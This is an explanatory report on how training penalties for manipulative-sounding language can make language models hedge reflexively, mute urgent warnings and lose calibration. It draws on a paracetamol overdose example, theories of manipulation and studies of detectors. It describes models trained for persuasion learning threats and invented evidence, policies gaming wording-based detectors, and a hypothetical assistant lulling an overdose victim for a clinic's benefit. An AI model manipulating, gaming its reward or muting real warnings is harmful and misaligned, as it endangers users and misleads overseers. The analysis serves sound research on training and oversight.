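# Hedging, flattened emotion and lost calibration when AI training penalizes manipulative-sounding language

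## The penalty and the worry about it

A manipulation penalty is an amount that a developer subtracts from a language model's reward during training whenever a detector flags one of the model's answers as manipulative. It is meant to discourage a model that talks to very large numbers of people from frightening or flattering them into beliefs they would otherwise reject.

Developers also want their models to tell people how sure they are. Anthropic wants its Claude models to be honest, and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists both "calibrated" and "non-manipulative" as parts of that honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, has a guideline called "Express uncertainty", as thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

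These aims can conflict. A detector can't observe intentions directly, so it has to rely on the text. If it penalizes strong or emotional phrasing, a model can avoid the penalty by qualifying everything it writes. Its true and urgent warnings may then sound much like its guesses.

### How a reward shapes what a model writes

The usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on why language models sound so confident, describes it in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers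 more likely. Researchers call the language model in this last stage the policy, because they treat it as choosing what to write.

A reward model turns an answer into a single number. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, set out the standard way of fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model. For two answers A and B to the same question,

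P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include the reasons for those choices. If raters tended to prefer longer or more confident answers, the scores will include that preference as well as whatever the raters cared about on reflection.

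In the method that Baldo and colleagues use, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. Training then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. One small deduction can therefore put two answers that the reward model rates almost equally on opposite sides of the average.

### Where the penalty enters

With a manipulation penalty, the policy trains on this quantity:

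training reward = task reward − λ × detector's verdict

The task reward is what the developer originally wanted to raise, often the reward model's score. The verdict may be 1 for "manipulative" and 0 for "not manipulative", or it may be a count or a degree. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much a bad verdict lowers the total reward. The detector has no influence when λ is zero, but when λ is very large, avoiding a bad verdict matters more to the total than answering well.

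Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a penalty of this kind. They had one language model play a prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and another play a juror, who reported a probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's task reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers also used the juror's model, in a separate role, as a judge that checked the prosecutor's arguments for 11 strategies they classed as misaligned, such as threats and false information. Each strategy it found subtracted 0.3 from the reward. One version of the juror started at a 10% probability of convicting, so persuasion could earn at most 0.9, which three flagged strategies would cancel. The study used fairly small models in a research set-up, and companies seldom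 publish the exact terms of their rewards, so it is hard to know how common such penalties are in commercial chatbots.

The same arithmetic can penalize things that have nothing to do with manipulation. Baldo and colleagues trained a model for clinical counselling and subtracted 0.5 for each bad habit that a judge found in a reply. A separate model wrote the list of habits as training went on. Two of them were kinds of hedged phrasing, so a penalty on wording can push towards directness as well as away from it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cruder penalty that depends only on vocabulary. The developers wanted to stop a model from thinking aloud in its final answers, so they reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to the number of words such as "wait" and "hmm".

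Another common term in the reward pulls the policy back towards its starting point. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as a deduction proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this training. Developers add it to keep the text fluent and to limit the ways a policy can exploit its reward. It can also counteract a manipulation penalty. If the starting model would have given a firm warning, the KL term lowers the reward for drifting towards a vague one, and the outcome depends on which deduction is larger.

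The worry is about manipulation penalties whose size changes with the wording even when the claim, the evidence for it and the speaker's aim stay the same. These can be called style-sensitive penalties. A manipulation penalty could instead depend only on whether the model had invented evidence, in which case it would not penalize a firm, truthful statement.

### The words at issue, and an overdose

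Three kinds of language recur in this subject. A certainty marker signals strong commitment to a claim, as in "there is no doubt that this drug harms the liver". A hedge weakens that commitment, as in "this drug may harm the liver". Emotive wording expresses or invites emotion, as in "this is terrifying, and every minute counts". *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how language models express uncertainty, calls certainty markers "strengtheners" and hedges "weakeners". It treats plain statements as a separate category. "This drug harms the liver" has no marker, but most people would still hear it as confident.

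A hedge is appropriate when the speaker is unsure, but a reflexive hedge is a problem because it appears whether or not there is any uncertainty. The emotional counterpart is flattened affect, where the expressed emotion stays mild however serious the matter is.

Suppose a user writes that they took a dangerous dose of paracetamol (Tylenol in the United States) earlier in the day and feel all right. An assistant could tell them plainly that this can destroy the liver, that feeling well doesn't mean they are safe, and that they must get emergency care now. It could instead say that large doses may affect the body and that they may wish to consider medical advice. Everything in the second answer is true, but only the first conveys how serious the danger is and how certain it is that the person needs help.

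Hospitals write more urgently than the second answer does. University Hospitals Sussex, in its leaflet for patients, warns of liver failure and death, explains that many people feel fine in the early stages, and tells readers to seek help immediately. North Tees and Hartlepool NHS Foundation Trust also tells people to get help right away even if they feel well. Speed matters because the antidote, N-acetylcysteine, is most effective within eight hours of the overdose, according to Patient.info's *Paracetamol overdose*. A person who reads the mild answer as a suggestion for tomorrow could lose those hours. Because they feel fine, the wording of the answer may be their main warning that something is wrong.

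The example also shows that "hedged" and "confident" are too coarse to describe a whole answer. The leaflets rightly say that taking too much "can" or "could" cause liver failure, because not everyone who does so will suffer it. But they tell people directly to go to hospital. A good answer likewise hedges about the uncertain outcome without hedging the advice.

OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in the Model Spec. On medical topics, the model should inform people without giving the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give, and OpenAI marks a bare diagnosis of a user's dizziness as a violation. Yet when a user talks of suicide in another example, the approved answer tells them to contact emergency services or a hotline right away if they are in immediate danger. A written rule can allow both kinds of answer, but whether a detector does depends on how it works.

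### The worry in four steps

The argument that a manipulation penalty could do harm runs as follows.

1. The detector reacts to wording. It flags the plain overdose warning more often than the mild one, although the two rest on the same facts and serve the same purpose.
2. Training responds by changing the wording. The policy gets more reward when it adds hedges and drops urgent language, so it does this more and more.
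3. Wording then tracks evidence and severity less well. Well-supported claims and shaky ones come out sounding alike, and so do emergencies and minor complaints.
4. Listeners act on wording, so they are worse off. They delay when they should hurry, or they stop being able to tell which answers to rely on.

The argument needs all four steps. If detectors ignore style, the existence of a penalty doesn't support the conclusion. If readers ignore style, the wording still loses something, but the loss is harmless. Each step also needs its own kind of evidence.

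The cleanest test of whether a detector penalizes forceful phrasing is to change only the phrasing, keep the claim, its support and the speaker's aim fixed, and see whether the verdict changes. Detectors' definitions give some grounds for suspecting that it would. Wei and colleagues count dictating what the listener should decide as coercion, and read literally, that rule covers "you must go to hospital now". But they class appeals to fear and time pressure as acceptable, so their rules don't ban alarm, and they wrote them for a courtroom. They also had people review the judge's verdicts, which is a sensible check but can't rule out a bias against forceful language, since people may share it.

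The best evidence of the penalty's effect would come from training the same policy twice, with and without the penalty, and comparing the answers. The policy might stop manipulating, which is what the developer hoped for. It might also just soften its wording, leave out the flagged claim, or find a manipulative approach that the detector misses. Experience with other penalties on wording helps only indirectly, because a word like "hmm" carries much less information for a reader than "you must go now".

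Establishing the third step requires a set of questions with known answers and known stakes, so that one can check whether firm language still goes with being right and urgent language still goes with danger. Counting hedges before and after training is not enough, because a model that drops unwarranted certainty markers has improved. The check on firm language measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the speaker is right. Severity is a separate matter, since a speaker can be very sure of something trivial or quite unsure about something that might kill.

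The last step concerns how readers respond, which only studies of people can decide. Researchers can give readers the same facts in different words and measure what they believe, what they choose and how quickly they act. Such studies should also test whether readers adapt. Even if readers learn to ignore the "may" that a particular assistant always uses, they don't recover the information the word used to carry. If the assistant answers questions about an overdose and a stiff neck in the same tone, the reader can't tell from the tone which is more dangerous, and must judge from the content or from prior knowledge. A person who has just taken too much paracetamol and feels fine may have very little such knowledge.

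### The case for the penalty

A serious opposing view is that the danger lies in the other direction, because language models already sound too sure and alarming language misleads people. On this view, a penalty that reduced both would do good.

*The Polite Liar* argues that when people compare answers, they mark down the ones that admit uncertainty, so the reward model learns to favour assertion and the policy learns to assert. When asked for a source, such a model may invent authors and a journal because that looks like knowledge. *Relying on the Unreliable* also points to reward training as a source of overconfident language, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) makes a related case about the confidence that models state in words when asked. If these papers are right, training has already pushed the model towards overconfidence before the manipulation penalty is applied, and a penalty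 that pushes the other way could leave it better calibrated than it was.

Paracetamol also shows how needless alarm can do harm. Suppose a user took an ordinary dose, misread the packet and panicked. A model that tells them their liver is at risk frightens them for no reason and may send them to a crowded emergency department. If it does this often, people will learn to disregard its warnings, including the person who has really overdosed. A model can also learn to use fear, because when its reward depends on what the listener does or believes, urgent language may increase that reward even when nothing urgent is happening.

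Defenders of the penalty can add that the overdose is an unusual case, chosen because firmness is plainly right in it. Most questions are about things like software libraries, history, minor symptoms and tax returns, and an assistant that is confidently wrong about these gives people no reason to check. On this view, unwarranted certainty can do much more harm than a needless hedge, which wastes a little time. Developers can write exceptions for emergencies.

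The defenders' position is strong, and much of it is compatible with the worry. A model can be too confident on average and still lose something valuable when a penalty makes it less confident. The two sides disagree about which statements the penalty weakens. If it mainly reduces confidence in unsupported claims and alarm about situations that don't warrant it, the defenders are right. If it reduces confidence and alarm equally everywhere, the model's average confidence may become more accurate, but the person with the overdose will get the same "may wish to consider" as the person who misread the packet.

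## When confident or emotional wording is manipulative, and what detectors react to

The person who overdosed and the person who misread the packet could get the same frightening answer, and it would mislead only one of them. A detector that penalizes only manipulation needs a definition that separates the two cases. Philosophers disagree about the definition, but under most of their proposals a frightening statement can be honest persuasion.

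### What manipulation is

Most accounts place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no real choice. The philosopher Robert Noggle surveys these accounts in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). His examples are everyday ones, such as guilt trips, nagging, and exaggerating the advantages of what the manipulator wants.

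The popular idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to make precise. A strict reading fits subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, but leaves out most of what people call manipulation. Someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip, for example, is still deliberating. A loose reading, which counts any non-rational influence, includes too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they don't seem manipulative. One could reply that appeals to emotion are sometimes rational, but then one needs another way to tell which ones are. Some philosophers have therefore stopped describing manipulation as bypassing reason. Massimo Renzo, for instance, holds that manipulators use a person's reasoning to make that person respond worse to the reasons they have.

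*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional and covert influence on someone's decisions that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". A vulnerability can be a mental shortcut that nearly everyone uses, or something personal like a fear or a money problem. Lying counts as a special case, since the victim decides based on a belief that someone has planted. An obvious objection is that nagging and peer pressure are done openly. Susser and his co-authors suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, but that seems unlikely when, for example, a teenager guilt-trips a parent into buying a new phone.

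In Noggle's own account, first published in 1996, to manipulate people is to try to get them into a faulty mental state. Beliefs, desires and emotions can all be faulty by their own standards. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can be faulty too, when someone dwells on a detail that matters little to the choice. Nagging fits this account badly, because a parent who gives in to a nagging child may believe nothing false. In 2025 Noggle therefore added that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

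El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people think or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision. The definition doesn't require intention, which makes it easier to apply to a language model. The researchers acknowledge that persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as when a fitness coach explains the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body.

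### When fear fits

Noggle's standard for emotions explains why a true alarm isn't manipulation. Fear fits when the danger is real and the fear is roughly in proportion to how bad and how likely the harm is. Someone who is frightened to learn that their liver may fail has understood their situation. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly treat relevant emotion as part of good deliberation, and they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, for instance by presenting isolated incidents as a trend. Under that definition, judging whether a warning is fearmongering requires knowing about the actual danger.

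Their list of manipulative strategies, however, puts fearmongering under a wider heading, "stimulation of negative emotions". They also suggest prompting a language model to detect manipulation by giving it both the definitions and the list. If a developer copied only the heading into the prompt, the detector would flag true warnings, such as one about liver failure, because they also stimulate negative emotions.

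Calm can also be unfitting. By Noggle's standard, a person who has taken a dangerous dose but feels no fear because they feel well is in a faulty emotional state, and an answer written to keep them calm would be manipulative. In a related account of character, the philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. She says the vice at the opposite extreme is not trying to stop someone from doing something very dangerous.

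### Four answers about an overdose

Consider four answers that an assistant might give.

- **The true alarm.** The user has taken a dangerous dose. The assistant answers, "This can destroy your liver even if you feel well. Go to an emergency department now."
- **The false alarm.** The user has taken an ordinary dose and has said so. The assistant gives the same answer, word for word, because frightened users are more likely to do as it tells them.
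- **The calm misleading answer.** The user has taken a dangerous dose. A clinic that wants fewer visitors runs the assistant, which answers, "Many people feel fine after taking extra paracetamol, so it may be reasonable to see how you feel tomorrow."
- **The overstated warning.** The user has taken a dangerous dose. The assistant answers, "You will certainly die unless you go to hospital now." The danger is real and the advice is right, but the certainty is false.

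The accounts classify them as follows.

| What makes an influence manipulative | True alarm | False alarm | Calm misleading answer | Overstated warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It escapes conscious reasoning | No | No | No | No |
| It is non-rational in any way | Perhaps | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| It is hidden and exploits a vulnerability | No | Yes, if intended | Yes | Yes, if intended |
| It produces beliefs or emotions that don't fit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a degree |
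| It meets the definition of El-Sayed and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Debatable |

The true alarm might count as manipulative under only one account, the same one that already handled the smoking pictures poorly. Under its strict counterpart, none of the four answers is manipulative, which is no more helpful. Under the other three accounts, the calm misleading answer is as manipulative as the false alarm. It uses a true statement, that many people feel fine at first, to create a false sense of safety, and it conceals whose interest that serves.

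The overstated warning is harder to classify. Its speaker means well but tries to produce a belief stronger than the evidence allows, which is enough to count as manipulation on Noggle's account. Under the definition for generative AI, the warning misrepresents the risk but may not damage the decision, since a fully informed person would also go to hospital. Even if the warning is manipulative, it may still be the right thing to say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed, for example by lives saved.

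Intention also complicates the false alarm. If the assistant had misread the dose, its warning would be an honest mistake, which isn't manipulation on accounts that judge the act from the influencer's side. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as one of these. With a language model, though, it may be impossible to tell whether a mistake was honest. Wei and colleagues asked the model whether false claims made by their courtroom prosecutor were true, and it became worse at recognizing them as false as training went on. The philosopher Michael Klenk offers a way around this problem by defining a manipulator as someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. A model that frightened every user regardless of the dose would come close to that description, whatever it "knew".

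A detector that reads only the assistant's answer can't tell the true alarm from the false one, because the two are worded identically. It would also need the user's message, which contains the dose, and some knowledge of what that dose does. The calm misleading answer has no certainty markers or emotive wording, and it includes a "may". A detector that goes by tone would rate it the safest of the four answers, although it is the most likely to get somebody killed.

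The wording does help with the remaining case, the overstated warning. "Certainly die" is an overclaim for almost anyone who might receive the warning, but recognizing this requires knowing that many overdoses don't kill. The word "certainly" is accurate in "smoking certainly raises the risk of lung cancer". So wording can classify at most one of the four cases, and only with the help of general knowledge.

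### What detectors respond to

Some measures of slanted language depend on wording by definition. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, a 2026 benchmark, compares 24 definitions of media bias. One definition illustrates neutral language with "Police dispersed the crowd after midnight" and biased language with "Police crushed a mob after midnight". Neither sentence indicates what the crowd was doing, and "mob" might be accurate if people were setting fire to cars. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) grades short news statements by the share of their words that three researchers marked as biased, with 10% or less counting as low bias and more than 30% as high. These are reasonable ways to study loaded language, but as manipulation detectors they would give a true alarm and a false one the same score if both used the same wording.

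Detectors trained on labelled manipulation are more sophisticated, but they can share the problem. In *Hidden Persuasion*, Akhynko, Kosovan and Trokhymovych (2025) built one to find ten manipulation techniques in posts on Telegram, a messaging service that many Ukrainians use for war news. They trained it on 3,822 posts in Ukrainian and Russian and tested it on 5,735 others, and it came second in a public competition. They report an F1 score for each technique, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). The detector scored 0.782 on loaded language, 0.467 on cherry-picking, 0.450 on appeals to fear and 0.287 on straw-man arguments.

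The scores don't clearly show that the detector is good at tone and bad at reasoning, because they depend partly on how common each technique is. Loaded language occurred in 2,959 of the test posts, so a detector that flagged every post would have scored about 0.68 on it. Flagging every post would have scored only about 0.15 on appeals to fear, which occurred in 449 posts. Compared with these baselines, the detector learned more about fear than about loaded language. A fairer comparison uses techniques that are about equally common. "Glittering generalities", which are vague and uplifting phrases, scored 0.644 with 723 posts, well above cherry-picking with 768. But clichés, which are also a matter of phrasing, scored only 0.328 with 695.

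The task's design matters more here than the scores. The competition defined manipulation as an attempt to influence people without clear factual support, yet Akhynko and colleagues set out to detect it "regardless of the factual support of the claim". Their system takes only the post as input, so it can't distinguish a well-founded warning from a baseless one if the two use the same words.

General-purpose language models have also been poor at detecting emotional influence, at least until recently. In *From Detection to Explanation*, Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 238 Polish dialogues and a list of 11 techniques, including guilt, shame and fear. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 0.633 and a recall of 0.496, so more than a third of its flags were wrong and it missed about half of what the experts had marked. GPT-4o found only 15%. These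 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the researchers kept only dialogues in which some model had already identified a technique correctly, which favors the models. Every dialogue contained at least one technique, so the study doesn't measure how often models flag conversations that contain none.

One of their dialogues shows that an "influence technique" need not be manipulative. A doctor faces someone with a knife who is talking about death, asks them to put the knife down, and offers love, understanding and help. The annotators correctly marked this as an appeal to the word "love", but that label doesn't establish that the doctor is manipulating anyone. A developer who subtracted reward for every marked technique would penalize an attempt to save a life.

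The crudest detectors count words. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) examined how badly this can go wrong. He tested whether four commentators on economics and world affairs sound more certain when their message is gloomier, using 32,625 sentences from 85 interviews. He first counted negative words such as "crisis" and certainty markers such as "absolutely" month by month, and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.93 for the four speakers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two standard word lists from other researchers gave similar results. When he had a language model classify every sentence by meaning instead, the correlations fell to between −0.51 and 0.21, and none was statistically significant.

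Part of the difference arises because the word list counted some hedges as certainty. The investor Ray Dalio said he could be fairly confident of some things "but never absolutely totally confident", and the list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty. It also counted "certain" in "to a certain degree". Of 547 Dalio sentences that contained a certainty keyword, the language model classified 135 as hedged and 88 as neutral, so the two methods disagreed about 41% of them. A penalty based on such a list would sometimes penalize a model for admitting doubt.

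The collapse of the correlations is weaker evidence of misread words than it looks, because the formula for the keyword scores may have produced some of the original correlation. As Chen prints it, the formula multiplies each month's score by the number of interviews that month. Busy months would then score high on every category, and any two categories would tend to rise and fall together. Consistent with this, the keyword scores for hedging also tracked negativity closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.88. There were also no human labels to check the disputed 41% against, though the examples are convincing.

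The same paper reports a smaller result that is more relevant to warnings. In random samples of individual sentences, negative sentences were slightly more likely to be emphatic, with average correlations of 0.18 and 0.12 using two different language models. If that holds elsewhere, people speak a little more forcefully about bad news, and a detector that penalizes emphasis would flag bad news more often even if it interpreted every sentence correctly.

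### Can a language model judge do better?

Developers can ask a capable language model to judge an answer, as Wei and colleagues did, instead of counting words, and can give it the evidence as well. This should help most with answers that are calm but misleading. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes an audit of 21,708 responses for political reframing, such as replacing a sensitive subject with a harmless label. The researchers rejected keyword methods because reframed answers contain no telltale words. They had Claude Opus 4.7 judge every response against a fixed set of rules and quote the passages it relied on, then had GPT-5.5 repeat the whole audit.

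There is also evidence that models can separate tone from other qualities. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026), a study of polarizing news, reports that its model-generated scores for emotional hostility and ideology were distinct from each other and from general sentiment. Agreement on the scores between GPT, Claude and Gemini models was above 97%. A smaller trained classifier did less well, distinguishing left-leaning from right-leaning articles with 75.4% accuracy on 99 articles from outlets not in its training data. Agreement between models, like human review, can't rule out a shared bias.

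The test described earlier, which changes only the tone and checks whether the verdict changes, would settle the matter. Akhynko, Markiewicz and Chen did not run it, and the news study did not include it. The nearest experiments hold meaning fixed and vary something else. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluators are Biased across Languages*, found that reward models and language model judges score the same content differently in different languages. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each judge's verdict on text with natural errors against its verdict on a clean copy. The same design could easily be used to test tone. The paper also cites earlier work in which rewording a judge's instructions, without changing their meaning, altered the verdicts. Judges that react to language and noise might well react to urgency too, but that is an inference.

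One comparison varies confidence, but its detector measures certainty rather than manipulation. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) changed "demonstrate" to "definitively prove" in a sentence about an effect on genes, and the classifier's score for high certainty rose from 0.989 to 0.998. The plain statement already scored near the maximum, so the stronger wording could add almost nothing. A penalty based on this score would fall about equally on all unhedged statements, with or without words like "definitively", and a policy could avoid it only by hedging.

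Checking facts doesn't fully stop wording from affecting the verdict. Wei and colleagues had their judge compare the prosecutor's claims with a fixed list of evidence, but the judge also applied the coercion rule that could flag "you must go to hospital now". Their example of coercive language, "I urge you to update your belief", contains no false claim and no threat.

So the first step of the argument holds for word lists and for any detector that sees only the answer, but it is plausible but unproven for a capable judge with access to the user's message and the evidence.

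### When wording is good enough evidence

Defenders of a penalty can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a detector can be useful without being right every time, just as doctors diagnose from imperfect symptoms. People also recognize loaded wording. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o mini agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of judgements about biased paragraphs, and another in which neutral rewording made news seem fairer to readers from the opposing side. When Wei and colleagues trained for persuasion alone in the courtroom games, coercive language and false information were among the habits that grew most, so a listener would have been right to become suspicious when the prosecutor's language grew more coercive.

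How far this reply goes depends on how common manipulation is among the answers that the detector checks. Take an invented detector that flags 80% of manipulative answers and 10% of honest ones, purely because of their wording. If a share *b* of all answers is manipulative, then

share of flags that are correct = 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*))

In the Telegram collection, 68% of the posts were manipulative. At that rate, 94% of the flags would be correct. If only 1% of answers are manipulative, about 7% of the flags are correct, and the other 93% fall on honest answers. Half the flags are correct when about 11% of answers are manipulative.

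Having half of the flags correct may not be enough. If muting one honest warning does ten times as much harm as letting one manipulative answer through, a penalty on flagged answers does more good than harm only when more than ten in eleven flags are correct. For this detector, that requires a base rate of manipulation above 56%. Wartime Telegram would exceed that rate. So would the courtroom games, where after persuasion training the judge found false information in 73% of games against a neutral juror and in nearly all games against a stubborn one. An assistant that mostly answers questions about spreadsheets and sore throats presumably would not, although its developer could measure the rate.

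This makes the defenders' case strongest where developers train a model to change people's minds, and much weaker for a general assistant. The calculation also assumes that the detector flags 10% of honest answers of every kind. Even if its average error rate improves, a detector that goes by wording will rarely flag an honest answer about spreadsheets and may flag nearly every honest answer about an overdose. If one honest answer in 200 is an emergency warning and the detector flags all of them, they add only half a percentage point to its overall false-alarm rate, so a developer who looks at the overall rate will hardly notice.

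Within that small group, a flag is also no evidence of manipulation. Honest and dishonest warnings about an overdose both sound alarming, so the detector flags them at the same rate. It passes only the mild answers, including the manipulative one from the clinic that wants fewer visitors.

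## How training responds to a penalty on wording

If a detector flags every warning that sounds alarming, honest or not, a model can reduce its penalties by making its warnings sound less alarming. Whether it learns to do so depends on how much reward the alarming wording earns when the danger is real.

### A policy with two wordings

Imagine a policy that warns people about possible dangers. In half of its cases the evidence is strong, and harm will follow 95% of the time unless the person acts. In the other half the evidence is weaker, and the figure is 55%. The policy can word each warning emphatically or mildly. Emphatic wording fits the strong cases and mild wording fits the weak ones, and the policy earns a reward *b* whenever the wording fits. The detector flags 60% of emphatic warnings and 10% of mild ones, whatever the truth, and each flag costs λ. The average rewards are then:

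| | Emphatic wording | Mild wording |
|---|---|---|
| Strong case | *b* − 0.6λ | −0.1λ |
| Weak case | −0.6λ | *b* − 0.1λ |

In weak cases, mild wording earns more at any λ. In strong cases, emphatic wording earns more only while *b* − 0.6λ is greater than −0.1λ, which means

λ < *b* / (0.6 − 0.1) = 2*b*

If *b* is 1, emphatic warnings survive as long as λ is below 2. Above that, the policy is mild in every case.

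The size of *b* depends on how well raters can judge whether the wording fits the evidence. Suppose a rater gives one point when the wording seems to fit. A rater who is always right gives fitting wording a full point more than unfitting wording, so *b* is 1. A rater who is right only 60% of the time gives fitting wording 0.6 points on average and unfitting wording 0.4. Training acts on the difference, so *b* is 0.2 and the limit on λ falls to 0.4. A penalty of 1 would preserve emphatic warnings if raters could check the evidence, but eliminate them if raters mostly couldn't. Raters may well be mostly unable to check medical warnings, since few people know at what dose paracetamol becomes dangerous.

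Suppose a listener knows how the policy behaves and acts only when the chance of harm is above 80%. While λ is below the limit, emphatic wording means a 95% chance and mild wording means 55%, so the listener acts only on emphatic warnings. Out of 1,000 cases, harm is coming in 750, and the listener averts 475 of them. Once λ passes the limit, every warning is mild. Mild wording now means 75%, the average of 95% and 55%, so the listener never acts. The listener still has the right average but can no longer tell strong cases from weak ones. A more cautious listener, who acts above 70%, now acts every time. This averts all 750 harms, but needless actions rise from 25 to 250.

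The policy described so far uses mild wording in weak cases even without the penalty, so the penalty seems unnecessary. Its defenders would object that real policies are emphatic in weak cases too, because raters like confident answers. An extra reward *c* for emphatic wording in every case represents this preference. The policy then uses emphatic wording in strong cases while λ is below 2(*c* + *b*), and in weak cases while λ is below 2(*c* − *b*). With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, those limits are 1.4 and 0.6. Without a penalty, this policy is emphatic about everything, and the listener again can't tell the cases apart. With λ between 0.6 and 1.4, it is emphatic only about the strong cases, and above 1.4 it is mild about everything.

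A crude penalty on wording can therefore correct an overconfident policy, even though the detector does not take the evidence into account. But this works only if λ falls within a range of width 4*b*, which shrinks as raters get worse at judging fit. When *b* is 0.05, λ has to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and when *b* is 0, no value works. Developers seldom know *b* or *c*, and both probably differ between topics, yet Wei and colleagues and Baldo and colleagues each used one fixed λ for a whole training run.

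### Gradual shifts and traps

The policy in the example switches wording all at once, but in practice the KL term, which pulls a policy back towards its starting point, can make the shift gradual. If that term has weight β, the best policy multiplies its starting odds of emphatic wording by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the reward for emphatic wording minus the reward for mild wording. In the first version of the example, with *b* = 1 and λ = 2.4, *d* is −0.2 in strong cases. Suppose the starting model was emphatic in 90% of those cases. With β = 0.1, training lowers that share to 55%, or to about 6% if λ rises to 3. With β = 0.01, the trained model gives almost no emphatic warnings even at λ = 2.4. Wei and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, though the effect of a given weight also depends on the training algorithm and the scale of the rewards.

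Reversing the shift can be harder than causing it. Baldo and colleagues used groups of 16 answers per prompt. If only 1% of a policy's answers to strong cases are emphatic, a group contains an emphatic answer about 15% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to under 2%. The other groups contain only mild answers, so they provide no information about whether emphasis would have earned a higher reward. A developer who notices the problem late and lowers λ may see little change for a long time.

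In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a small model to write social media posts about news articles, rewarding posts that resembled ones that had done well on Bluesky. They also subtracted reward for copying the prompt, repeating phrases and several other faults. The positive rewards were typically between 0.1 and 0.8, and the penalties could add up to more than that. The model began copying simple, familiar text, which seldom triggered a penalty. In an earlier run, after about 100 steps, all eight of its answers to a prompt were often identical, consisting of the article's title and a link. Because identical answers earn identical rewards, the model could learn nothing from them.

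Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60 to 75% and recommend that the combined penalties never exceed half of the typical positive reward. Their account is informal, has no controlled comparison, and gives 0.85 as both the original and the reduced maximum penalty. The model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Still, the failure is the one the two-wording example predicts when λ is too large.

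However, their rule of thumb, which compares a penalty with the "typical reward", needs a correction before it is applied to a reward model. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no natural zero, so adding ten points to every score would make any penalty look smaller beside the typical reward without changing the model's predictions. It is more useful to compare the penalty with *b*, the reward that an answer loses when its wording stops fitting the case.

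### A prosecutor trained with a penalty

In their courtroom games, Wei and colleagues trained larger policies with a penalty aimed at manipulation itself. Their prosecutors were Qwen3 models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 100 trials held out of training, against the stubborn juror who started at a 10% probability of guilt. After 200 training steps with the deduction of 0.3 per misaligned strategy, the average number of such strategies per game had fallen by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger.

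The penalized prosecutors also improved less at persuasion than those trained for persuasion alone. Training for persuasion alone had increased the shift in the juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, gains of roughly 75% and 130%. With the penalty, the gains were 27.3% and 26.0%. The comparison is rough, because the penalized models also had a prompt that defined the allowed and forbidden strategies. The results improved when the researchers first trained the prosecutors on honest speeches written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72.1% and 60.5%, and persuasion rose by 31.0% and 48.5%.

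Wei and colleagues divide the misaligned strategies into coercive ones, such as threats or dictating what the juror should believe, and distortive ones, such as inventing or misquoting evidence. Most of the reduction in misaligned strategies came from the coercive group. One plausible reason is that a prosecutor can delete "I urge you to update your belief" without changing the rest of the speech, but to stop inventing evidence, it has to make a case from the evidence it was given. Consistent with this, the penalized models used fewer misaligned strategies but didn't get much better at recognizing invented claims.

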